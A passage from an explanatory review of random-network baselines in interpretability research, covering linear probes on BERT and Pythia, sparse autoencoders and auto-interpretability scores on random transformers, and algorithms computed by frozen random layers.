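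They also found that the random baseline needs as many dimensions as the trained encoder, because a classifier with more inputs has more adjustable weights. When sorting questions by type, InferSent scored 90.8% with 4,096 dimensions. Pooling the original 300-dimensional embeddings gave 81.5%, but randomly projecting them to 4,096 dimensions gave 88.8%. Matching the sizes reduces the apparent gain from training from 9.3 points to 2.0.

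### Sentiment in BERT

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues applied the formal random-network test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomisations for each. The first task was to tell positive from negative film reviews. They averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from IMDb and fitted a linear probe at every layer. They measured accuracy by tenfold cross-validation, fitting the probe on nine tenths of the sentences, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every sentence had been in the test set once.

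Every layer of the pretrained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. An earlier version of the paper reported the same result with only 20 random networks, so having too few of them does not explain the lack of a significant difference.

This result could mean that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment, or that the probe and the test were too insensitive to detect what it had learned. Méloux and colleagues attribute the random networks' high scores to the input, which contains words like "wonderful" and "dull". This explains why the random networks score well, but BERT could still have learned more about sentiment than the probe can get from those words alone.

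The test could easily miss a small improvement from training. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of around 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.014. If the random networks' scores vary by that much and the trained network's score is equally uncertain, the trained network would have to beat the random networks' average by about 0.023 to reach p < 0.05. The test would then miss a true advantage of 0.02 nearly 60% of the time.

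The probe is also large enough to overfit. By Cover's count, a linear boundary in 768 dimensions can produce almost any labelling of the 900 sentences in each fit. Unless the fitting procedure penalises large weights, overfitting makes the differences between the networks harder to see. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) compared training sets of 2,000 to 100,000 sentences and found that results were least stable with the smallest and largest sets. The BERT probes had less than half as many sentences as the smallest of these sets.

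The true advantage from training may also be small for this kind of task. Wieting and Kiela found that InferSent, a trained encoder, beat the best random encoder by only 1.6 and 0.5 points on two sets of film-review sentences.

However, the trained network's advantage in Zhang and Bowman's study was larger when the probe had less training data. If BERT's averaged activations put "superb" close to "wonderful", a probe that had seen only one of them should be able to classify the other, and 900 examples should be enough to show this. The lack of a clear gap between the trained and untrained networks is therefore evidence against a large learned contribution to this measurement. It is much weaker evidence against a small contribution, or against sentiment that BERT represents at individual words and that averaging dilutes.

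The trained network's advantage over the random ones tended to grow in the later layers, as we would expect if BERT built up some sentiment information from layer to layer. This is only weak evidence, because the layers belong to one network and process the same sentences, so their results aren't independent.

A confidence interval for the increment would be more informative than the lack of significance. An interval from −0.01 to 0.01 would show that training added little that this probe could read, while one from −0.02 to 0.06 would leave the question open. Running the same test on a BERT trained to classify sentiment would also help. If the test couldn't distinguish even that network from the random ones, its result for ordinary BERT would mean very little.

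Another option is a task that word counts can't solve, such as negation. Suppose a probe adds up a score for each word and labels a phrase positive if the total is above zero. To classify "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" correctly, it would need a negative score for "not" to bring "good" below zero and a positive one to bring "bad" above zero. The score can't be both, so a linear probe on averaged random word vectors must get at least one of the four phrases wrong. A network that had learned how negation works could make all four easy to classify.

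### Parts of speech

The second task used 500 sentences of news text. Méloux and colleagues fitted one logistic regression per layer to predict each word's part of speech from BERT's activations. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier work. Only the probes on those layers were significantly more accurate than probes on the random networks, and the differences were much smaller than those against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

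This fits what Zhang and Bowman found. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a random network that preserves word identity already does well. Training can help with words like "run", which may be a noun or a verb depending on context, and with words missing from the probe's examples. The 500 sentences are also about as many as in Zhang and Bowman's 1% condition, where the advantage of training was easiest to see.

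Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack learned syntax. The caution about sentiment applies here too. Testing all 12 layers after BERT's embeddings adds a further difficulty, because a Bonferroni correction would require p < 0.0042, which 100 random networks are too few to reach. This correction is probably too strict, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. Comparing BERT's best layer with the best layer of each random network would require only one test.

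### Place coordinates and the trained embeddings

The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents where places are. Méloux and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of each place name and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. They scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average location.

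This time they randomised only the transformer blocks, the layers after the embeddings, and kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through all the random blocks. The trained model's final layers scored significantly higher than that, about 25 standard deviations above the random networks' average (Z ≈ 25).

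Unlike the baseline in the sentiment experiment, this baseline keeps whatever the embeddings learned about geography. If the trained and random blocks had scored the same, that would not have shown that Pythia had learned no geography, because most of the 0.45 at the embeddings could have been learned.

To find out how much of the score came from the trained embeddings, we would have to randomise them as well. Even then, the score might not drop to zero, because place names contain clues. A probe could learn that places with names ending in "-grad" tend to be in eastern Europe, and random embeddings would preserve that ending as long as the tokenizer made it a separate token.

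The Z of 25 is strong evidence that the trained blocks differ from random ones, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. If the random networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, a Z of 25 would correspond to a gap of 0.05 and a trained score of 0.43, which is still below the 0.45 at the embeddings. Blocks that passed the embeddings along unchanged would also beat the random networks, because random blocks damage the information. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to represent space beyond what is in its embeddings. To support that conclusion, the final layers have to beat the embeddings' 0.45 as well as the random networks' 0.38.

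### Drug-likeness in a molecule generator

A trained and an untrained network can also score the same on a probe even though training clearly changed what the network can do. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) studied SynFlowNet, a generative flow network (GFlowNet) that designs molecules by choosing a series of chemical reactions. GFlowNets learn to build many different objects that earn a high reward. The reward here was a standard measure of drug-likeness, which combines simple properties of a molecule into one number.

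One study recorded a trained network's activations for 32,054 molecules and fitted linear probes for eleven properties, including drug-likeness, size and polarity, then repeated the process with an untrained network of the same design. For drug-likeness, R² was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with the untrained one. Training raised R² by at most 0.036 on any property, and the untrained network scored slightly higher on molecular size.

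Each of these properties follows from the structure of the molecule, which the network receives as input, so the probes are much like a probe for food words. A baseline without a network reached 0.612 for drug-likeness using counts of chemical features and a standard molecular fingerprint. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, so overfitting didn't cause the high scores. That check didn't use an untrained network, so it couldn't show whether training the network mattered.

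For molecular size, the tie is partly a ceiling effect, since the trained network's R² was 0.996. Drug-likeness left much more room for improvement. Even the chemical features reached an R² of only 0.612, because drug-likeness combines its components nonlinearly and a linear probe cannot reproduce that combination. A trained network could have computed the combination itself and represented the result in a form a linear probe could read, but these activations showed no sign of that, even though drug-likeness was the reward.

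Training had still worked, since the trained network generates molecules with high rewards and the untrained one cannot. A S and colleagues conclude that their probes are "insensitive to what training accomplished". The network's task is to choose the next reaction, and none of the eleven probes tested for information about that choice. A better target might be the reward that the network can still reach from a half-built molecule. Estimating that reward would help the network choose reactions, and the reward depends on more than the molecule's current properties.

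Molecules from the same generator often share a core structure, so A S and colleagues repeated the probes with no core structure appearing in both the training and the test set. The score from chemical features fell to 0.568, while the trained network's score barely changed, leaving it 0.019 ahead. This doesn't show that the lead came from learning, because they ran the untrained network only on the original split. The untrained network receives the same molecular graphs, so its score might have changed just as little.

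The comparison also uses only one untrained network, so the formal test could not give a p-value below 0.5. This matters little for drug-likeness, where a gain of 0.005 would be negligible even if it were real. But the largest gain on any property, 0.036, could have come from training or from chance in the one random draw. The trained network's weights no longer exist, but its saved activations do, so anyone could compare them with activations from more untrained networks.

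## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

A probe tests for a property that the researcher chose in advance, such as sentiment or drug-likeness. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits activations into thousands of units, called latents, and the researcher then works out what each one responds to. Because there are so many latents, researchers often have one language model describe them and another test the descriptions, and then report the average score. SAEs trained on random transformers can get average scores about as high as SAEs trained on real ones.

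### How an SAE rewrites activations

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few ingredients. Given a list of d activations x, the encoder computes m latents, where m is usually much larger than d:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then adds up one fixed direction d_i for each active latent:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

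Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_m). The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity so that only a few latents respond to any one token. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents, setting the rest to zero.

The motivation for SAEs is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network with 512 dimensions may represent many more than 512 features by giving each its own direction. This works as long as few features are present at once. An SAE is meant to recover those directions, but its training objective depends only on the activations, not on what the transformer does with them. An SAE can therefore fit any set of vectors that each combine a few directions from a larger set, regardless of where those directions came from.

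Two common scores measure the quality of the copy. Explained variance is the share of the variation in x that x̂ reproduces. The loss score measures how much of the transformer's ability to predict text remains when x̂ replaces x, compared with deleting the activations. The loss score means little for an untrained transformer, which assigns almost equal probability to each of some 50,000 tokens. Its loss is near ln 50,000, or 10.8, with or without the activations, so the score is a ratio of two tiny differences.

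### How a program scores a description

Researchers use an auto-interpretability score to measure whether a person could understand the latents, which neither of the other scores measures. A language model reads passages in which a latent is strongly active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. A second model then uses only that description to predict where the latent is active in new text.

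In "detection", the second model judges whether a whole passage activates the latent. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens highlighted, not always correctly, and judges whether the highlighted tokens fit the description. The usual summary is the AUROC, the probability that a correct example gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

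Using a language model to describe latents is attractive because it is cheap. EleutherAI, which publishes an open-source pipeline for this, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

If a latent is active only on the word "papers", its description is "the word 'papers'", and in fuzzing the second model only has to check whether the highlighted word is "papers". A latent that responds to sarcasm would be more interesting, but it would probably score lower, because its description is vaguer and the second model has to recognise sarcasm. Scores are therefore higher for latents that are easy to describe, and a latent can be easy to describe even if the transformer has learned nothing.

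### The 2023 control

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), the first large demonstration of SAEs on a language model, already included a random-network baseline. The paper studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 latents. For the baseline, the researchers shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which keeps the same set of weights but destroys their arrangement, and then trained an SAE on the shuffled transformer.

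Many of the random transformer's latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues found no interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone does.

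Their automated score, by contrast, had a higher median for the random transformer's latents. Claude wrote a description of each latent from 49 examples, then used the description to predict the latent's activity, on a scale from 0 to 9, for every token in 60 short passages. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity.

Bricken and colleagues explain this in an appendix. The random transformer's latents fell into two clusters, one of single-token latents and one of latents that responded to unrelated things. They counted a latent as single-token if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 of its top examples. The random transformer had more single-token latents than the trained one, and they were purer, responding to the same token even when only weakly active. Among the remaining latents, the trained transformer's scored higher, while the random transformer's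 scored about as badly as individual neurons.

A median or mean over all latents mixes the two clusters, so the random transformer can score higher overall without scoring higher on either cluster. Suppose single-token latents score 0.9 in both transformers, and the others score 0.5 in the trained transformer and 0.2 in the random one. If a fifth of the trained transformer's latents are single-token, its average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. If three fifths of the random transformer's latents are single-token, its average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

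The passages used for scoring add to the effect. Twenty of the 60 contained a latent's top-activating tokens in other contexts. A single-token latent is also active in those passages, so a simple description still predicts its activity. A latent that responds to "the" only in mathematical writing should be inactive when the word appears elsewhere, and its description has to be precise enough to predict that.

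Two other measures favoured the trained transformer. In one, Claude used the same descriptions to pick out which tokens in a list a latent makes more likely to come next. Half the tokens in the list were correct. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained transformer and 0.5 (chance) for the random one. The random transformer was bound to score at chance, because its shuffled output weights have no connection with what activates a latent. The trained transformer's score is still informative, because SAE training doesn't use the output weights and so can't have produced the match by itself.

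The other measure was the judgement of a team member who did not know where each latent came from. The scoring partly decided this comparison in advance too, because three of the 14 points were for sensible effects on the next token, which a shuffled transformer can't have. Even a perfect single-token latent from a shuffled transformer could score at most 11.

### Five versions of Pythia

The 2023 control covered one small, single-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues extended it to full-sized language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (January 2025), retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* for ICLR 2026. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open model family whose developers also released the step-0 weights.

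For each size, they trained TopK SAEs on activations from the trained model and from four altered versions. Two versions had random weights scaled to match the trained weight matrices; one kept the trained embeddings and the other randomized them too. The third used the step-0 weights. The fourth was a noise control that drew a new random embedding every time a token occurred.

Training changes both the size and the arrangement of the weights, so a difference between the trained model and its step-0 version might come from size alone. Using a random network with weights matched to the trained model's scale removes that explanation, but such a network doesn't correspond to any point in training, and its signals can be much larger than at step 0. In the published examples from layer 12 of the largest model, the top activation was about 13 for a step-0 latent and 46 for one from the scale-matched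 network with trained embeddings, though a comparison of single latents is only suggestive. Both kinds of random network gave auto-interpretability scores close to the trained model's, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the scale of the weights.

The SAEs had up to 128 latents per dimension, typically 64, with 32 latents active at a time. Heap and colleagues scored a sample of 100 latents from each SAE.

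| Pythia model | Trained and random models compared | Further checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | Similar on fuzzing and detection | Five random seeds; SAEs trained on ten times as much text |
| 160M | Similar on fuzzing and detection | From 16 to 128 latents per dimension, and 16 or 32 active |
| 410M | Similar on fuzzing and detection | SAEs trained on ten times as much text |
| 1B | Similar on fuzzing and detection | Much smaller SAEs; SAEs trained on far less text |
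| 6.9B | Similar on detection | Individual latents compared by score and token entropy |

In the three smallest models, the scores fell in later layers for both the trained and random versions. The 1B model showed no overall decline. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made no qualitative difference, so too little training data does not explain the similarity between trained and random models.

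Unlike the other networks, the noise control produced latents that had low scores and were active on a wide mixture of tokens. The pipeline therefore doesn't give everything a high score. It gives high scores when a word has the same vector each time it occurs, which is true of every random network except this one. The high scores on random transformers come mostly from structure in the input, the same kind that let a probe find food words in random activations.

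Results from the 1B model give a reason to distrust auto-interpretability scores that doesn't depend on a random network. Heap and colleagues trained some deliberately crude SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time. As expected, explained variance and the loss score were clearly worse, but the auto-interpretability scores hardly changed, which makes them a poor guide to how much of the model an SAE has captured.

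A sample of 100 latents is also too small to reliably reveal a modest advantage. If the AUROC varies between latents with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.015, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.021. A true gap of 0.03 at any single layer would therefore often go undetected. Similar trained and random scores across many layers and model sizes make a large gap unlikely, but they don't show that the scores are equal.

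Noise affects other SAE scores too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, partly by scoring the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds. Two SAEBench metrics failed more than one check, and Chanin recommends not using them. The remaining metrics were noisier and worse at distinguishing between SAEs than their wide use would suggest.

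### Words, meanings and token entropy

Some of the latents that Heap and colleagues print from the random networks respond to one token across unrelated meanings, which the average does not show. One from the step-0 network is active on "trainers" in sentences about tennis coaches, training simulators and running shoes. Its automatic description starts with nouns for people who train others, then adds units of measurement and abbreviations, where a person would have written "the word 'trainers'". Another latent, from a scale-matched network, responds to the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the Russian surname "Dovlatov".

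An SAE can easily produce latents like these. As the section on probes showed, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a latent whose direction matches the vector for "trainers" will barely respond to other words. There are also enough latents for every token, since an SAE on Pythia-6.9B with 64 latents per dimension has 262,144, about five for each token in the vocabulary.

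To measure the difference between such latents and more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of the tokens on which each latent is active. If p_t is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose with depth in the trained model but not in the random ones, which fits the usual view that later layers combine words into broader concepts.

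Entropy alone can't identify abstract latents, because the noise control had high entropy too. A latent that is active on an arbitrary jumble of tokens can have the same entropy as one that responds to every way of expressing regret. Combining entropy with description scores was more useful. Heap and colleagues plotted both for individual latents of Pythia-6.9B and found that in the random networks, latents active on more kinds of token had worse descriptions. In the trained model this relationship was weaker, and some latents with high entropy still had descriptions that predicted well where they were active.

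This is the study's best evidence that training added something an SAE could find, and the average had hidden it. But it comes from samples of latents in one model, and Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary.

The measure also misses an important class of learned latents. In one of their larger SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of context. In a smaller one, a latent for "the" in mathematical text made words like "denominator" more likely to come next. Its entropy would be close to zero, like that of the "trainers" latent in the random network, even though it depends on the surrounding text and has a sensible effect on the prediction. A better measure would be how much of a latent's activity can be predicted from the current token alone. The token would predict nearly all of the activity of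 the "trainers" latent but very little of the mathematical "the" latent's, because most uses of "the" are not mathematical.

### How random layers keep or create sparse structure

Single-token latents explain the descriptions, but in many settings the SAEs also reconstructed activations from random transformers about as accurately as those from trained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this could be because the input to a transformer already has sparse structure that random layers preserve, or because random layers produce that structure themselves.

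Preservation is easy to show for a layer without a nonlinearity. Suppose each activation vector is a sum of a few features plus noise, x = Dz + ε. Here z lists how strongly each feature is present, with mostly small entries, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The list z hasn't changed. Only the directions have, from the columns of D to the columns of WD. If three features were present before, the same three are present afterwards, so an SAE has the same kind of problem to solve whether W is trained or random. (W must not squash the directions together so much that the noise hides them.)

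Real layers have nonlinearities, so this argument covers only part of what they do. Heap and colleagues therefore generated artificial data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five present at a time. An SAE with a suitable sparsity penalty recovered the original directions almost perfectly. They then passed the data through a random two-layer network with a ReLU and trained new SAEs on the output. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the data but no features.

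SAEs trained on the data before it passed through the random network could reconstruct the structured data with far fewer active latents than they needed for the noise. After the network, the difference was small, and the output had become fairly sparse for either input. Part of the sparsity was therefore architecture-driven structure that came from the random network itself. This makes an SAE's accurate reconstruction of activations with few latents weak evidence of any features in the input, let alone learned ones.

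Heap and colleagues repeated the test with published word vectors from GloVe, an older method for representing words. These vectors were only slightly sparser than Gaussian noise, and the difference was smaller than it had been for the artificial data. Passing either the vectors or the noise through a random network again made them easier to reconstruct sparsely. They found some support for both explanations but did not decide which matters more in a full transformer.

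The noise control suggests that reconstruction scores and description scores have different causes. Random layers may make even noise look sparse, which would improve reconstruction scores, but the noise control's latents still had poor descriptions. Latents had good descriptions only when each word had the same vector every time it appeared.

### The replies and the change of title

The January 2025 title is easy to read as a verdict on SAEs, and many people did. Commenters in the LessWrong thread mentioned earlier mostly accepted the results and blamed the score. One cited Leo Gao, first author of an earlier paper on scaling SAEs, who was ready to bet that latents from random networks would be "qualitatively much worse" than those from real language models. Another pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had run the same kind of control in 2023, and that all the random-network latents printed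 in the new paper's appendix were single-token.

The printed examples support this, except for one latent whose description mentions a second word. But one of the three latents printed for the trained model, from its first layer, responds to "Security" in much the same way. Single-token latents are common in trained models too, so finding one doesn't show whether it came from a trained or a random network.

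The same commenter suggested that no random transformer would have a latent that tracks position in the text. This is less convincing, because some transformers add a separate vector for each position, and random weights would preserve those vectors just as they preserve word vectors. An SAE might then find position latents even if the transformer was never trained.

A commenter in the thread who was more pessimistic about the method was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model, since they are trained only on activations, which carry the data's structure. Nothing in the study refutes this. The entropy results show that some of what an SAE finds depends on the model's training, but not how much. A trained model's activations also contain the structure of its input.

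How much this matters depends on what someone wants from an SAE. In a later exchange on the Alignment Forum, Marks was content to treat SAEs as a tool for "fancy clustering" that loosely connects the clusters to a model's internal mechanisms. If someone uses the clusters to form hypotheses and tests those another way, it does little harm if some of the clusters also exist in a random network. It is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to list a model's true features and treated high scores as a sign of progress. The Google DeepMind post under discussion reported disappointing results with SAEs but still credited them with finding far more structure than chance would give. SAEs trained on random transformers also beat chance, so a comparison with chance can't show how much of the structure is learned.

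The conference version shifted the emphasis from SAEs to the metrics, a change reflected in its new title. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs capture nothing more from trained transformers than from random ones, and they say their result does not mean that SAEs miss meaningful features in real models. They recommend using random baselines routinely, along with metrics meant to measure how abstract a latent is.

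### Board positions and word categories

Trained and random models are easier to tell apart when the score depends on information that a single token doesn't contain. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained SAEs on small language models that predict the next move in written records of chess and Othello games. Because the state of the board is known at every point, they could check the latents against it directly instead of having a language model judge descriptions. They tested whether some latent was active exactly when, say, a knight was on f3, and whether the latents together were enough to reconstruct the board.

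SAEs trained on random versions of the models did much worse on both measures. A latent that responds to the text "Nf3" is active when the knight moves there, but not ten moves later when the knight is still on the square. To score well, a latent must track the position, but the game record lists only the moves. Single-token latents, which did so well on auto-interpretability, therefore contribute little to these scores. This kind of test suits few subjects, because most, such as news articles, have no known state like the chessboard to check against.

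Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found a clear difference without using an SAE at all. They took the individual dimensions of a language model's activations and kept only the sign of each, positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, they chose up to 50 example words and scored every dimension by

(1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|) / 2

where p⁺ is the share of the example words for which the dimension is positive and p⁻ is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means the sign has nothing to do with the concept. Each concept's score is that of its best dimension.

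The best dimension's score, averaged over about 175 concepts, was between 0.85 and 0.88 in four trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 in randomly initialised models. At most 11 of the concepts were detectable in the randomly initialised models.

The random networks' scores of 0.60 to 0.68 are about what chance would produce. If each sign were a coin toss, the share of positive signs in a dimension across 50 example words would have a standard deviation of 0.071. Among 2,560 such dimensions, the number in the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5, the most extreme share is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from one half, which gives a score of 0.63. When Nalagatla and colleagues chose the example words at random instead of by meaning, 95% of the trained models' scores fell below a cutoff of between 0.63 and 0.65.

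The random networks do no better than chance here because a category consists of many words, and random weights give words such as "cat" and "horse" unrelated vectors. The method also has no fitting step, so it cannot memorise a list of animals as a probe could.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the model learned the categories. Nalagatla and colleagues also applied their method to the trained embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, and detected nearly all the concepts there, so a random network that kept the trained embeddings might have scored far better than a fully random one. The gap is strong evidence that training grouped words by meaning, but the later layers may have contributed little to that grouping.

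One finding in the same paper failed the random-network baseline. When Nalagatla and colleagues plotted all the dimensions across a model's layers, the lines formed a diamond-shaped lattice that looked the same for every prompt. Randomly initialised models for language, images and sound produced the lattice too. The researchers concluded that the lattice comes from overlaying many nearly independent dimensions, and that training changes its shape but does not create it. They stopped studying the lattice and looked at the dimensions one at a time.

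### What a tie means for a single latent

When SAE latents from trained and random transformers get the same average auto-interpretability score, a high average is not evidence that an SAE has found anything the transformer learned. A high score for a single latent isn't evidence of this either, since the latent for "trainers" could also get one. But equal averages don't affect evidence from a latent's other properties.

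Bricken and colleagues investigated several latents in detail, including three that responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to those containing ordinary text. The latents also made plausible base64 tokens more likely to come next. Removing a latent's contribution, a test called ablation, can show whether the model relies on it. The random transformer's average score doesn't change what these findings or an ablation test show about a latent.

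A correlation between latents from separately trained transformers doesn't prove that the latents are learned, because it can come from the input text. Bricken and colleagues compared their latents with those from a second transformer trained from a different random start. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match, against 0.46 for neurons, and the letter-preferring base64 latent had a correlation of 0.85. But latents for the word "papers" in two random transformers would also correlate almost perfectly, because the word occurs in the same places whichever network processes the text.

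The natural test is to search a random transformer's SAE for the closest match to each latent from the trained transformer, using the same number of latents and the same text. If the closest match has a correlation of 0.95, training wasn't needed to produce that pattern of activity. If it reaches only 0.2, while a second trained transformer has a match at 0.9, the latent probably depends on training. The result for the third base64 latent is hard to guess, because it responded especially strongly to one token, "ICAgICAg" (six spaces in base64), and a random transformer could easily have a latent for that token.

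## Untrained networks whose structure is real: algorithms, number units and brain prediction

If an SAE latent in a random transformer responds to the word "trainers", describing it that way is correct even though the transformer never learned the word. Researchers have reported more surprising findings in untrained networks, including layers that can add numbers, units that respond most strongly to faces, and activations that predict recordings of human brains. Some of these results are discoveries about random networks themselves, while others come from a simple property of the input that passes through the network.

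### Addition with frozen random layers

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) asked what a transformer can do if its inner layers are never trained. They froze the attention and feed-forward layers at their random starting values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding, a matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a prediction. In one task, they trained about 90,000 weights and left 25 million random.

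In the first task, modular addition, the network had to add two numbers below 199 and wrap around at 199, so that 150 + 100 gives 51. The test used number pairs that never occurred in training. In the second task, the network read up to 30 marker-value pairs, then had to give the value paired with one of the markers. In the third, it had to add two ten-digit numbers, and in the fourth, it had to judge whether a string of up to 60 parentheses was balanced. The table gives the median test accuracy of two-layer networks over ten random starts.

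| Task | Only the ends trained, width 1,024 | Only the ends trained, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 1.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Finding a value | 100.0% | 7.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0% | 26.6% | 100.0% | 53.0% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100.0% |

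Two results suggest that the trained embeddings don't simply store the answers. Zhong and Andreas tested how much they can store by giving the network 262,144 pairs of numbers, each with an arbitrary answer to memorise. A fully trained transformer of width 128 memorised 80.5% of them, and one with frozen inner layers memorised 4.5%. The held-out pairs in modular addition are stronger evidence, because there was no stored answer to look up and the frozen layers had to combine the two numbers.

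A linear probe would have missed this ability. Training only the unembedding amounts to fitting such a probe to the last layer of an ordinary random network. On modular addition, this reached 47.9% accuracy on the training pairs but only 0.4% on the held-out pairs, compared with 0.5% for guessing. On the task of finding a value in a sequence, it reached 17.7%, compared with about 14% for picking one of the sequence's values at random. The random layers can add only when the embeddings supply the numbers in a suitable form.

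For modular addition, the trained embeddings placed the numbers around circles, as they do in fully trained networks, which lets a network add by rotating. In the task of finding a value, the attention patterns also resembled those of trained models. In the first layer, each value attended to its marker, and in the second, the final token attended to the value with the matching marker.

The parentheses task is much weaker evidence than the other three. Training only the unembedding gave 92.3% accuracy, and a transformer whose attention just summed the preceding tokens got 97.3%. With summing in place of attention, accuracy was only 17.7% on finding a value and 26.4% on ten-digit addition, so those tasks need real attention.

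### How embeddings put random weights to use

A simplified version of attention shows why random weights can be good enough. How strongly one token attends to another depends on a score, qᵀMk, where q and k are the two tokens' vectors and M is a matrix of frozen random weights. Suppose there are m markers, and that each has one token for its place in the list and another for the final question, as in Zhong and Andreas's task. We want the score to be high when the two match and low otherwise. Put the m question vectors in the columns of Q, the m list vectors in the columns of K, and the desired scores in a table A. We then need

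QᵀMK = A

Choose K at random and let B = MK. If the rank of M is at least m, the columns of B are independent, and the equation has the solution

Q = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Aᵀ

This is nearly the same formula that let a probe pick out food words from random activations. Suitable embeddings make M match markers even though M wasn't designed to. The formula also suggests why width matters. In a transformer of width 16, M has rank at most 16, too low to set all the scores freely for 30 markers. Even a fully trained transformer of that width found the right value only 12.0% of the time.

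Zhong and Andreas call the general effect subspace selection. Training the embeddings steers the activations into a few directions in which the random layers happen to compute the right function. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variance in the random network's first-layer activations, compared with 22% in the fully trained network. If the variance were spread evenly over all 1,024 dimensions, ten would account for 1%. The directions were mixtures of many neurons, since the ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 3%. In the task of finding a value, however, the fully trained network's activations were more concentrated than the random network's.

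If the explanation is right, random layers should do poorly on computations that need many dimensions at once. Zhong and Andreas tested this by training only the input and output layers of a random transformer to imitate another, smaller random transformer. The error rose sharply as the smaller transformer's width increased from 12 to 32.

Language also seems to need a wider network. On a collection of simple children's stories, a transformer of width 512 with frozen layers was about as uncertain about the next token as if choosing among 14 equally likely ones. Full training reduced this to about four, and a fully trained transformer of width 32 did roughly as well as the frozen one. The frozen transformer's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. For example, one contains the line "Max saw a loud noise coming from the tower."

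Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithms are present in a transformer before training, up to a choice of how to encode the input and output. But that choice leaves a lot of freedom. The matching example shows that embeddings can make random attention produce any small table of scores, so training the input and output encodings accounts for part of the result. The result also doesn't mean that an untrained model can add, or that full training arrives at the same mechanism, which Zhong and Andreas leave open.

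Still, the frozen layers do carry out the computation. If an interpretability method finds circular embeddings or marker-matching attention in such a network, the finding is correct, even though 25 million of the weights are random. Researchers who train anything around a random network, even just its embeddings, can therefore give the network the ability they wanted the baseline to lack.

### Units that prefer a number

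Vision researchers have looked for structure in untrained networks because it might show how newborn animals can tell, without experience, roughly how many objects they see. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots. Some units responded most strongly to a particular number of dots.

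The same group's full paper, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021), traced the preference to combinations of units whose activity rises with the number of dots and units whose activity falls. Suppose every unit outputs zero instead of a negative number. For n dots, one unit computes 10 − n and another computes n − 10. A third unit that subtracts both outputs from 5 will peak at ten dots and output zero below five or above 15. Among thousands of random combinations, some will have a peak like this.

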